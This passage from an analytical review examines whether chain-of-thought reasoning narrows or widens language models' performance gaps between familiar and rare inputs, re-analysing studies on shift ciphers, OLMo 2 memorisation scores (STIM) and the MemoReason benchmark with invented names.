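How common a shift is also seems to have affected GPT-4's final answers after it wrote out its steps. Its steps were less accurate at shift 13 than at shift 4, as the longer route through the alphabet would predict, but its answers were more accurate. The nonsense strings are the best evidence, because in a string like "xcbrouw" the other letters don't help in guessing a missing one. On these strings, GPT-4 gave the right answer after 19 of 84 incorrect chains of steps at shift 13, compared with 1 of 79 at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift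 13 it could either use the letters it had written or decode the input directly from memory. At shift 4, it may have had only the written letters. Shifting letters in the wrong direction can't explain this difference, because those mistakes would show up in the steps.

These counts don't fit Prabhakar and colleagues' statement that overall accuracy is "generally lower" than the accuracy of the steps, with a larger drop for unlikely answers. In the table, final answers are more accurate than the steps in three of the four groups, and only nonsense strings at shift 4 show a drop. The counts for the answers are probably right, because the totals of 70 and 26 match the accuracies in the paper's abstract. The statement refers to a graph of all 25 shifts, and the other shifts may behave differently, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that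 GPT-4 drifts toward likely words, which helps when the right answer is a likely word and hurts when it isn't.

Models can also depart from their steps for reasons unrelated to familiarity. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) uses the term "unfaithful conclusion" for a final answer that contradicts or ignores the preceding reasoning, as when a model works out that x = 5 and then concludes that x = 7. It suggests that developers don't explicitly train models to summarise their reasoning faithfully, and that the most recent text influences the conclusion too much. Those causes may have contributed here, but they don't explain why GPT-4 contradicted correct steps much more often when the answer was nonsense.

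### Hidden steps and faulty examples

Writing out steps might help because the written letters are useful, or because writing them gives the model more time to compute. To find out which, Prabhakar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and reveal only the final word. In a second version, they first showed a full example, then the same example with asterisks, and asked GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down. Accuracy in both versions was about as low as with direct answers, which indicates that GPT-4 needed the letters in the text.

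When GPT-4 had no letters to work from, its wrong answers were often words connected with codes and computers, such as "encryption", "decoded", "Javascript" and "Instagram". This is what we would expect from Bayes' rule when a model can barely distinguish which answers fit the input.

Errors in the solved example had much less effect on GPT-4's accuracy, which stayed about the same in two tests. In one, the researchers replaced the decoded letters with random ones, so the steps gave w, a, b, i, but the example still gave "stay" as the answer. In the other, they described a shift of 13 but used a shift of 14 in the example. GPT-4 seems to have learned the format of the steps from the example and the cipher itself from training.

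This differs from addition in base 9, where solved examples helped GPT-4 a great deal. The faulty prompts that Prabhakar and colleagues print all describe a shift of 13, the most common shift in GPT-4's training data. A faulty example might do more harm with a rule that is rare in that data.

### o1 on common and rare tasks

Unlike GPT-4, which wrote steps because it was prompted to, o1 had learned to do so in training, so it might have been less subject to these effects. McCoy and colleagues tested the preview version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on tasks from their earlier work on how next-word prediction shapes models.

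They compared a common and a rare version of five tasks:

- decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 or 12
- translating into the usual or a rare form of Pig Latin
- forming an acronym from the first or the second letter of each word
- applying a common or a rare linear formula
- sorting a list forward or in reverse

The five older models in the comparison did much better on the common version of at least some tasks. o1 did about equally well on both versions of all five tasks. On acronyms, it scored 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters.

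Scores like these leave almost no room for a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used only words that began with i, so the first letter no longer settled the order. o1 then did much better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the ciphers, they used messages that were less probable as text. o1 still decoded high-probability messages about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, but it decoded medium- and low-probability messages better at 13.

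Comparing shifts of 12 and 13 is a good control for difficulty, because the more common shift, 13, moves each letter further through the alphabet. But it doesn't control for direction, since shifting the wrong way gives the wrong letter with 12 and the right one with 13, which is half the alphabet. The sorting result doesn't have this problem, although putting words in reverse alphabetical order could be slightly harder in itself.

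OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported how many tokens it contained. o1 used far more tokens for the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks, even though it scored nearly the same on both versions. On the other three tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for both versions. The extra reasoning may have kept accuracy level on some rare tasks, but the token counts alone can't prove it.

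o1 was almost equally accurate on common and rare versions of the tasks, but output probability had a clearer effect. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Output probability also had an effect on three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping each article with the word before it. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

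McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model that generates text from probabilities may favor likely text while it writes the chain, as earlier models did. If o1 also chooses among several chains, it may favor one that leads to a more plausible-looking answer. Because the chain was hidden, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether o1's final answers departed from correct steps, as GPT-4's did. The experiment also didn't include o1 without reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning itself changed either gap.

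### Later models on ciphers

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compares direct answers with written steps more closely. It tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on encoding and decoding real English words and random nonsense words. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other left the format open. With the open prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letters when decoding but not when encoding. The table averages the encoding and decoding results, and D is calculated from the paper's accuracies.

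| Shift | Answer only: real words | Answer only: nonsense | Open prompt: real words | Open prompt: nonsense | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 10% | 82% | 16% | +12 |
| 6 | 11% | 0% | 40% | 20% | +9 |
| 9 | 4% | 2% | 34% | 18% | +14 |

The gap between scores on real and nonsense words widened at all three shifts. Each score is based on only 50 questions, so any one of these increases could be due to chance. On average, the gap grew by about 12 points, with a standard error of roughly 6. The low starting scores also made a wider gap more likely, as they did for GPT-4.

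By contrast, the gap between the common shift of 3 and the rarer shift of 9 shrank, from 60 points to 48 for real words and from 8 points to −2 for nonsense. With written steps, GPT-4o decoded nonsense correctly 28% of the time at shift 3, 40% at shift 6 and 32% at shift 9, so the familiar shift gave it no visible advantage. On real words, it scored 100%, 80% and 68%. As with o1, steps seem to help more with a rare task than with an unlikely answer. The samples are small, though, and because a shift of 3 is also easier than a shift of 9, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

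GPT-4o also had trouble using correct intermediate work. When asked to write a table of letter substitutions before answering, it got the substitutions right every time, but at shift 9 it decoded or encoded only 2% of the texts correctly. It did no better on real words than on nonsense at that shift, so a preference for likely words can't be the main reason for the errors. The table lists the letters in alphabetical order, and the model still has to look up each letter of the message without writing down the result.

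The reasoning models that Musawi and Lu tried had a new problem with nonsense text. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, often wrote that its decoded text might be wrong because it wasn't English, and ran out of space before giving a final answer. It decoded none of the nonsense texts correctly. DeepSeek-R1 raised similar doubts about the one nonsense text it decoded, but it reached the right answer. It then failed all five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, despite writing correct steps. The right answer is "udnler coptzh", and in four of the five attempts the only error was two neighboring letters swapped. Neither the right answer nor the wrong ones look like English, so these errors probably came from miscopying rather than from relying on familiar patterns.

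Doubting an answer because it looks wrong is a reasonable way to catch mistakes in ordinary messages. But when the correct answer is nonsense, this doubt means that longer reasoning gives the model another chance to be misled by familiar patterns.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused Prabhakar and colleagues' words, taking 25 from the most likely bin at each of the 25 shifts. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 79.5% and the largest Llama 3.1 scored 44.2%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 93.6% at low reasoning effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high. At these scores, common words were almost too easy to reveal a gap between shifts. However, a different step-by-step prompt cut o3-mini's score at high effort to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to answers in the wrong format.

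Chen and colleagues' own method has a model write a strategy for each of three sample questions and combine these into one instruction for the task. For the largest models, the instruction helped more at rare shifts than at common ones. It raised Llama's overall score to 61.4% and GPT-4o's to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues think it served as a reminder to wrap around at the ends of the alphabet, which models can get wrong in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Scores at common shifts also had less room to improve. The result suggests that the content of the steps can affect the gap between common and rare shifts, but it doesn't show how steps compare with direct answers, because both conditions used steps.

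Results on longer texts are more mixed. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models three encoded texts with their solutions and asked them to work out the code and decode a new text, on average 134 characters long. The codes included rot-13 and Atbash. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z, and is probably much rarer online than rot-13.

| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
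| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2% | 3.1% | 35.1 points |
| o1 | 59.9% | 79.0% | −19.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 14.9% | 17.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 58.8% | 14.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 75.2% | 8.0 points |

o1 did better on the rarer code, whereas GPT-4o could hardly solve it. But the two differ in more than their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a closer pair, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model. R1 was far more accurate on both codes, yet the gap shrank by only 3 points, with a standard error of about 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had a smaller gap than either of them. Reasoning training clearly raised accuracy on the rare code, but these results don't establish that it consistently reduced the advantage of the common one.

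A newer method measures a model's preference for certain shifts by using questions with no right answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, so a model without a preference would spread its probability evenly, but none of the three did. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 concentrated its probability on a single small shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The test used the models' probabilities for each answer, with no written reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning step by step would weaken the preference.

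Current chatbots no longer struggle with ordinary rot-13 messages. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) found in an informal test that even "instant" models, which answer without long reasoning, could read one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception because its safety filters flagged the message and paused the chat. The test used plain English and the most common shift, which is the easiest combination for a model that relies on familiar patterns.

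Frontier models now also break far more complicated codes. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five of them, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of a set of cryptographic schemes with known practical weaknesses. They also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which no practical attack was known. The second group is harder as well as less familiar, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. The results show how far models have advanced since GPT-4, which scored 32% on seven-letter words. Testing whether unlikely answers still put models at a disadvantage would require nonsense strings and rare shifts, at a length where the models still make mistakes.

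## Sums, counting and book titles with rare inputs

OpenAI has not released the training text of GPT-4 or o1, so researchers studying ciphers had to estimate from C4 how common each shift was. Li and colleagues chose OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that should require less guesswork because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training text. According to Li and colleagues, the only other models with fully open and searchable training text were the Pythia family, and Pythia solves fewer than 5% of the GSM8K school maths problems. OLMo 2 is small by current standards, and its developers have since released a successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

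Li and colleagues gave the model four tasks, each in a familiar and a rare version.

| Task | Familiar version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | 1,319 problems from GSM8K | The same problems with larger numbers, with decimals or in base 2 |
| Formula calculation | 1,314 formulas taken from GSM8K solutions | The same three changes |
| Counting | 6,000 lists of up to 20 common fruits | 17,500 lists with rarer fruits or more than 20 items |
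| Capitalisation | 1,500 book titles to put in title case | The same titles, capitalising only the last word |

To make the numbers larger, they replaced each number v with p₁ × v + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are random prime numbers between 10 and 30. In one of their examples, 220 + 23 − 80 becomes 2437 + 270 − 897, which fits p₁ = 11 and p₂ = 17. To get decimals, they divided every number by 100, so 10 CDs become 0.1 CDs. In base 2, 10 CDs at $15 each become 1010 CDs at $1111 each. Larger numbers and decimals are rare content, while base 2 is a rare rule. The accuracy figures combine all three changes, so we can't tell which one reduced accuracy the most.

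In the counting task, the model saw a list containing two kinds of fruit and had to say how often one of them appeared. The common fruits included apples, pears and oranges, and the rare ones included ugli, pitanga and keule. Li and colleagues classed a fruit as common if its name occurred at least 100,000 times in the text they searched.

The prompts contained eight solved examples for the maths and counting tasks and five for capitalisation. The examples gave only the answer in the direct-answer prompts and also showed the working in the step-by-step prompts. They matched the version of the task, so a base-2 problem followed solved base-2 problems. This makes the comparison between direct and step-by-step answers fairer.

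### Steps helped the familiar formulas most

The table gives accuracy in each condition. A positive D means that steps widened the gap.

| Task | Familiar: direct | Familiar: steps | Rare: direct | Rare: steps | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | n/a | 82.0% | n/a | 25.6% | n/a |
| Formula calculation | 33.3% | 89.8% | 11.3% | 39.3% | +28.5 |
| Counting | 40.5% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 19.2% | +4.8 |
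| Capitalisation | 87.5% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 53.1% | −66.1 |

Li and colleagues left out direct answers for applied maths because the model did so poorly. The gap was large (56.4 points) with step-by-step reasoning, but without direct answers for comparison, we can't tell whether the steps changed it.

In formula calculation, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 56.5 points on familiar formulas and 28.0 points on rare ones, although the proportional gain was larger on the rare ones. The form of the steps may explain part of the difference. Each step in the solved examples is a whole sum, such as 32 + 42 = 74, so the steps break a formula into sums but don't break a sum into digits. With small numbers, the model can probably recall most of the sums. With 2437 + 270, or with two long strings of ones and zeros, it still has to do an unfamiliar calculation in one step. A prompt that worked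 digit by digit might have helped more with the rare formulas.

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to counting, raising accuracy slightly on the familiar lists and lowering it slightly on the rare ones. With thousands of lists, the change is probably not due to chance alone.

It's less clear that rare fruits made the rare lists harder. The lists had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 items, and the fruits fell into five bands of frequency, which makes 25 combinations. Li and colleagues describe the rare set in one place as lists that are long or have rare fruits, and in another as lists that are long and have rare fruits. The number of lists fits the first description better, because only 6 of the 25 combinations meet both conditions. On that reading, 9 of the 19 combinations in the rare set are long lists of common fruits, such as a list of 50 apples and pears.

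Li and colleagues also found that the model typically made its first mistake around the eighth step in both versions. If rare names made each step harder, the first mistake should have come earlier in the rare lists. The lower accuracy may therefore come mostly from length, since a longer list has more steps where the model can go wrong.

### Book titles

Capitalization is the only task in which steps favored the rare version, mainly by lowering accuracy on the familiar one. Accuracy on ordinary titles fell by 60.8 points, while accuracy on the rare last-word task rose by 5.3. Steps turned a gap of 39.7 points in favor of the familiar version into one of 26.4 points in favor of the rare version. If accuracy on ordinary titles had not changed, the gap would have narrowed only to 34.4 points.

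Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall well-known titles when it answers directly, and that writing out steps gives it more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4's accuracy on standard ukulele chords halved when it wrote out steps, which fits the same explanation.

The prompts could also explain this result. For ordinary titles, the solved example goes through the words one by one, so a title of 11 words needs a long chain. The example for the last-word task has a single step, which finds the last word and capitalises it, so the familiar version required much more writing than the rare one. The example for ordinary titles also gives an incomplete rule, which is to capitalise the major words but not short conjunctions. The model must decide whether to capitalise words such as "of" and "the", so it could follow the rule sensibly and still write a title that differs from the one on the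 book.

In this task, unlike the other three, the rare version may also be easier, because it changes only one word. Familiarity still seems to matter, since the model did much better on ordinary titles when it answered without steps.

Li and colleagues conclude that chains of thought amplify the gap between familiar and rare inputs. The formula calculation results support this if the gap is measured in percentage points, and the counting results support it weakly. The capitalisation results are evidence against it, but they show more about how spelling out something memorised hurts performance than about any benefit for unfamiliar inputs.

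### How STIM scores a token

Li and colleagues also examined the reasoning chains to see whether the model relied on memorised patterns. Their method, STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization), resembles an earlier measure from *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024), which defined a kind of memorisation as the correlation between a model's output probabilities and frequencies in its training text. STIM calculates such a correlation for one token at a time.

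For each version of each task, Li and colleagues set out to sample 200 chains that led to a wrong answer and 200 that led to a right one. They then chose one step from each chain using VersaPRM, a model that rates reasoning steps from 0 to 1. In the chains with wrong answers, they took the first step rated below 0.9 as the first mistake, since later mistakes often just follow from it. In the correct chains, they took the lowest-rated step for comparison. GPT-4o then identified the tokens that made each wrong step wrong.

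For each token in the chosen step, STIM takes the 20 tokens that OLMo considered most likely at that point. It ranks them by the model's probabilities and again by how often they occur in a large body of text alongside part of the context. It does this for three parts of the context:

- The local score uses the words immediately before the token. STIM finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the text followed by this token, and counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows the same run.
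- The mid-range score uses what the model has already written. STIM finds the shortest stretch of the answer that leads the model to write the token even without the question. It then picks the five most influential words in that stretch and counts how often each candidate occurs near them.
- The long-range score uses the question in the same way, again with the five most influential words.

Each score is a Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, n is the number of candidates and there are no ties, then

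ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A score of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five candidates instead of 20, for the number that follows the word "appearing":

| Candidate | Rank by the model's probability | Rank by frequency after "appearing" | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
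| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The values of d² add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4.

A token's overall memorisation score is the highest of its three scores, and its dominant source is the part of the context that produced that score.

In one of Li and colleagues' real examples, OLMo had to count the pitangas in a list of pitangas and yumberries. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The token 5 scored 0.81 for local context, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. The high local score means that OLMo's ranking of the candidate tokens closely matched how often each one follows the preceding words in ordinary text. Li and colleagues conclude that frequent phrases influenced the answer more than counting did.

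That may be right, but other explanations also fit the score. Immediately after answering 5, the model listed five positions (1, 2, 5, 7 and 10), so its answer matched its own faulty list. Small numbers are also both more common in text and more plausible as counts for a short list. A model that tried to count but got an uncertain result could rank the candidates similarly.

Their second example comes from a base-2 formula. OLMo correctly multiplied 100101100 by 0.1, which halves it in base 2, and got 10010110. It then converted the result to base 10 as 180 instead of 150. The token 180 had a local score of −0.19 and a mid-range score of 0.09, so Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to the question, where 180 was most strongly linked to strings such as "111110100".

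### How far to trust the scores

A correlation over 20 candidates is noisy. For unrelated rankings, the score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the 0.24 and the 0.03 for the pitanga token could both be noise. The overall score is also biased upward because it is the highest of three scores. If the three were independent and the rankings were unrelated, it would average about 0.19.

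Li and colleagues tested whether the overall score could find the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. The highest-scoring token was one of these in about 30% of the wrong steps, compared with about 14% for a token picked at random. In applied maths, the figures were over 40% and about 15%. The scores therefore contain some information about mistakes. But picking at random is a weak baseline, because the candidates include words such as "Rick" and "killed" as well as numbers. A rule that always picked a number would probably do better than chance in the maths tasks too.

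The labels are uncertain. As a check on VersaPRM, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed to find a wrong token in at most 2.5% of the steps VersaPRM had selected. However, their prompt stated that the step was wrong and required GPT-4o to choose at least one token, so the check had little chance of revealing VersaPRM's mistakes.

There is also a problem with the text in which Li and colleagues counted words. They name OLMo 2's training text as Dolma 1.7, and their published code searches that collection by default. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the developers' account of the model, describes a different mix, in which 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens come from a web collection called DCLM. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mix includes only five parts of Dolma 1.7, covering academic papers, maths and encyclopedia articles. These make up less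 than 3% of the total by Walsh and colleagues' figures.

Li and colleagues therefore seem to have compared the model's choices with word counts from a collection that it mostly didn't train on. This may matter little for ordinary phrases, since those common in one large collection are usually common in another, but it could matter more for rare fruits and long binary numbers. The correct text was available in principle, because *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the search tool infini-gram, lists a separate index for OLMo 2 13B with 4.6 trillion tokens.

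After the main stage of training, the developers trained OLMo 2 for a shorter stage that drew on a pool of about 10.7 billion tokens of maths text. Much of this text was synthetic, and the pool included the training problems from GSM8K. The model may have learned some of its best-learned arithmetic patterns in this stage, and counts from Dolma 1.7 would largely miss them.

The search tool may also bias the results toward local patterns. It, infini-gram, counts phrases exactly but is less precise when counting words that occur near each other. By default, it looks for them only within 100 tokens, and when a word is common it estimates the count from a sample. According to the documentation, this can give a count of zero even for simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil". Counting errors usually weaken a correlation. Here they would weaken the mid-range and long-range scores but not the local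 ones, so STIM may attribute too many mistakes to local patterns.

### Higher scores, but a smaller share of local errors

In three of the four tasks, memorisation scores were higher on the rare inputs than on the familiar ones. In the fourth, counting, the scores were similar. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model often relies on memorised patterns when an input is unfamiliar, even where they don't fit.

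They also found that correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on familiar inputs, but lower scores on rare inputs. This makes sense if following common patterns helps on common problems and hurts on uncommon ones.

The sources of the wrong tokens seem to tell a different story. The table shows what share of them had each dominant source.

| Task | Version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
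|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | Familiar | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Applied maths | Rare | 47.4% | 29.9% | 22.7% |
| Formula calculation | Familiar | 51.7% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| Formula calculation | Rare | 44.3% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| Counting | Familiar | 52.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Counting | Rare | 66.3% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Capitalisation | Familiar | 64.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| Capitalisation | Rare | 64.9% | 18.5% | 16.6% |

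The local share fell in applied maths and formula calculation, rose in counting and stayed the same in capitalisation. Li and colleagues interpret the two declines as less reliance on familiar patterns. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs stop the model from using local shortcuts in the harder tasks, and that it may use more structured reasoning instead.

This doesn't follow from the table, because STIM defines all three sources as forms of memorisation. It has no category for reasoning, so the three shares always add up to 100%. When the local share fell by 19.9 points in applied maths, the mid-range share rose by 17.2 and the long-range share by 2.7. At face value, the model replaced one kind of familiar pattern with others.

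STIM also gives every wrong token a dominant source, even if all three scores are close to zero. In the abstract of the conference version, published in November 2025, Li and colleagues write that local memorisation leads to up to 67% of wrong tokens. This is the study's best-known figure, and it matches the 67.3% for familiar applied maths. The local score was the highest of the three for those tokens, but it may still have been low, and the figure doesn't show that memorisation caused the mistakes.

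The decline in formula calculation may also be partly due to chance. The model got 89.8% of 1,314 familiar formulas right, so only about 134 answers were wrong, fewer than the 200 that Li and colleagues planned to sample. The decline was 7.4 points, and its standard error would be 5 to 6 points with roughly one wrong token per answer. The decline in applied maths is much too large to be explained by chance.

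### Shares and rates

The share of errors from one source is the proportion of all errors that come from it. The rate is how often those errors occur across all problems. The share can fall while the rate rises if total errors grow quickly enough.

That probably happened here. In applied maths, the model got 18.0% of the familiar problems wrong and 74.4% of the rare ones. Multiplying these figures by the local shares gives a rough rate of local errors:

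| Task | Wrong answers: familiar | Wrong answers: rare | Local errors per 100 problems: familiar | Local errors per 100 problems: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | 18.0% | 74.4% | 12 | 35 |
| Formula calculation | 10.2% | 60.7% | 5 | 27 |
| Counting | 56.9% | 80.8% | 30 | 54 |
| Capitalisation | 73.3% | 46.9% | 47 | 30 |

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer involves about the same number of wrong tokens in both versions, so the rates are approximate, but the differences are large. Local errors became about three times as common in applied maths and five times as common in formula calculation, the two tasks in which Li and colleagues see less reliance on local patterns. In applied maths, the local share fell to 47.4%, but it would have had to fall to about 16% to keep the rate at 12 per 100 problems.

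The rate went down only in the capitalisation task. The local share barely changed there, and the rate fell because the model made so many mistakes on ordinary titles when it wrote out steps.

The rates fit the higher memorisation scores on rare inputs better than the shares do, but they don't prove that the model relied more on familiar patterns. Large numbers and base 2 make problems harder, so the model makes more mistakes of every kind, and STIM will attribute a good part of them to local context whatever their real cause.

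For base 2, a more direct test would be to count how often the model gives the base-10 answer, as *MatheMagic* counted ordinary answers to altered arithmetic. Li and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o include an example of such a mistake. In a base-2 problem, a chain of thought multiplies 11 by 1111 and gets the base-10 product, 12221, instead of 101101. Li and colleagues don't report how common these mistakes were.

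Even a real decline in local errors couldn't be credited to the written steps, because Li and colleagues used STIM to score only step-by-step answers, comparing familiar chains with rare ones. To test whether steps reduce reliance on memorised patterns, they would need to score the same token with and without steps, such as the first token of 1810, the final answer to 2437 + 270 − 897. If steps helped, that token's memorisation score should be lower when the model had worked through the sum first, and the drop should be larger for rare formulas than for familiar ones.

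### The same analysis on a smaller model

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using the applied maths and capitalisation tasks. The average memorisation score was again higher on rare inputs, rising from 0.43 to 0.482 in applied maths and from 0.346 to 0.415 in capitalisation.

The difference between correct and incorrect steps also reappeared, but it was small. On familiar inputs, correct steps averaged 0.392 and incorrect ones 0.356. On rare inputs, correct steps averaged 0.443 and incorrect ones 0.468. Even correct steps scored higher on rare inputs than on familiar ones, so a high score doesn't by itself show that memorisation caused an error.

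The local share of wrong tokens fell from 57.1% to 42.3% in applied maths and rose from 47.6% to 51.5% in capitalisation, much as it had in the larger model. The two models have the same design and nearly the same training text, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model's size. It may not appear in a different family of models, though, and the similar results don't confirm Li and colleagues' interpretation of it.

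They give no accuracy figures for the smaller model, but it's possible to estimate whether its local errors became less frequent on rare problems. Walsh and colleagues report that it solves 85.1% of ordinary GSM8K problems, so it gets about 15% wrong. Multiplying this by the share of those errors that are local gives 8.5 local errors per 100 familiar problems. On rare problems, 42.3% of its errors are local, so local errors would be less frequent there only if the model got fewer than about 20% of the problems wrong. The larger model got 74.4% of them wrong.

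## Passages and logic problems with invented names

Li and colleagues' rare inputs were usually harder as well as less familiar. Replacing real names with invented ones should avoid much of this problem, since the reasoning stays the same. *MemoReason*, a set of test questions that researchers from BNP Paribas, Sorbonne University and Criteo released in September 2026, does this with reading passages.

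The dataset has 100 passages, mostly the openings of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions each. The researchers made ten more versions of every passage, with invented people, places and organisations, and different dates and numbers. Each of the 1,200 original questions has ten matched versions.

One passage is about an invented country called Velanthor. The original is almost certainly Wikipedia's article on France, so the two versions would line up like this:

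| | Real passage | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| Short-lived state that followed | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
| War during which it dissolved | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Current system of government | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
| Who formed it, and when | Charles de Gaulle, 1958 | Tarvien Molquesp, 1949 |

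The question is how many years passed between the liberation and the formation of the current system. In both versions, the reader must find two dates and subtract. The answer is 1949 − 1938 = 11 in the invented passage and 14 in the real one.

Random replacements would soon produce nonsense, so each passage comes with rules that the new names and numbers must satisfy:

- If a passage reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.
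- A number in front of a plural noun must be at least 2.
- Events stay in their original order, and if one happened a year after another, it still does.
- New numbers stay fairly close to the old ones, so that nobody lives to be 800.
- The name of a country must match the adjective for its people.

A program then chose numbers that satisfied all the rules for a passage. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and invented names, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking the drafts. They corrected almost half of the questions and answers. They also searched the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

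The rules preserve the logic of a passage, but not everything a name conveys. Replacing "Fifth Republic" with "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", for example, turns what sounds like a system of government into what sounds like a committee. Some of the difference in scores could come from awkward replacements like this one.

### Lower scores for all nine models

The questions come in four types. Extractive questions ask for a fact stated in the passage, while arithmetic, temporal (about dates and durations) and inference questions require reasoning. Each type includes questions whose answer changes with the names and numbers, questions whose answer stays the same, and questions that can't be answered from the passage. For the last group, the right reply is that the answer cannot be determined.

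The table shows how accuracy on the reasoning questions changed, in percentage points, when invented passages replaced real ones.

| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | No answer in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | +4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
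| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |

When the answer changed, every model's score fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all nine drops were statistically significant. These drops were similar even though the models ranged from a small one released in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The drops were usually largest on inference questions, where they ranged from 7.4 to 15.7 points. On arithmetic questions, they ranged from 1.4 to 7.2 points.

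The drops were mostly smaller when the answer stayed the same, and only three were significant. Awkward wording alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because the models read the same invented passages for both kinds of question. The answers that change are names, dates and numbers specific to the subject, which a model is more likely to remember from training. Invented names are also improbable text, and GPT-4 and o1 both did worse on ciphers when the answer was improbable.

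Invented names occasionally helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they hurt more often. In an average invented version, the model missed 5.5% of the questions it had answered correctly on the real passages. About 2.1% of its correct answers on invented passages were to questions it had got wrong in the real version.

### OLMo with and without a chain of thought

The researchers told the models to use only the passage and to reply with the answer on a single line. Models trained to reason before answering could still do so, and the scoring program ignored everything before the final line.

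OLMo-3-7B-Think writes a chain of thought, while OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answers directly. On the reasoning questions, Think beat Instruct by 15.00 points on real passages and 12.62 points on invented ones. The familiarity gap, which is accuracy on real passages minus accuracy on invented ones, was therefore larger for Think (D = +2.38 points). The researchers conclude that the chain of thought made the model more accurate but no more robust to unfamiliar input.

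However, the whole increase comes from the questions that the passage can't answer. On these, Think did 5.5 points worse with invented passages, while Instruct did 4.2 points better. The two models' drops were almost the same on questions whose answer changed, and Think's drop was smaller on questions whose answer stayed the same. Without the unanswerable questions, Think's gap would have been about 1 point smaller than Instruct's. The 2.38-point increase probably has a standard error of between 1 and 2 points, so it could be due to chance.

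Unanswerable questions also differ from the others because they test whether a model declines to answer. The researchers suggest that a real name can lead a model to answer from memory when it should decline, and that an invented name removes this influence. That would explain why Instruct improved, but not why Think got worse.

The results also vary by question type. These are the drops on questions whose answer changed:

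| Question type | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Temporal | 15.6 | 3.7 |
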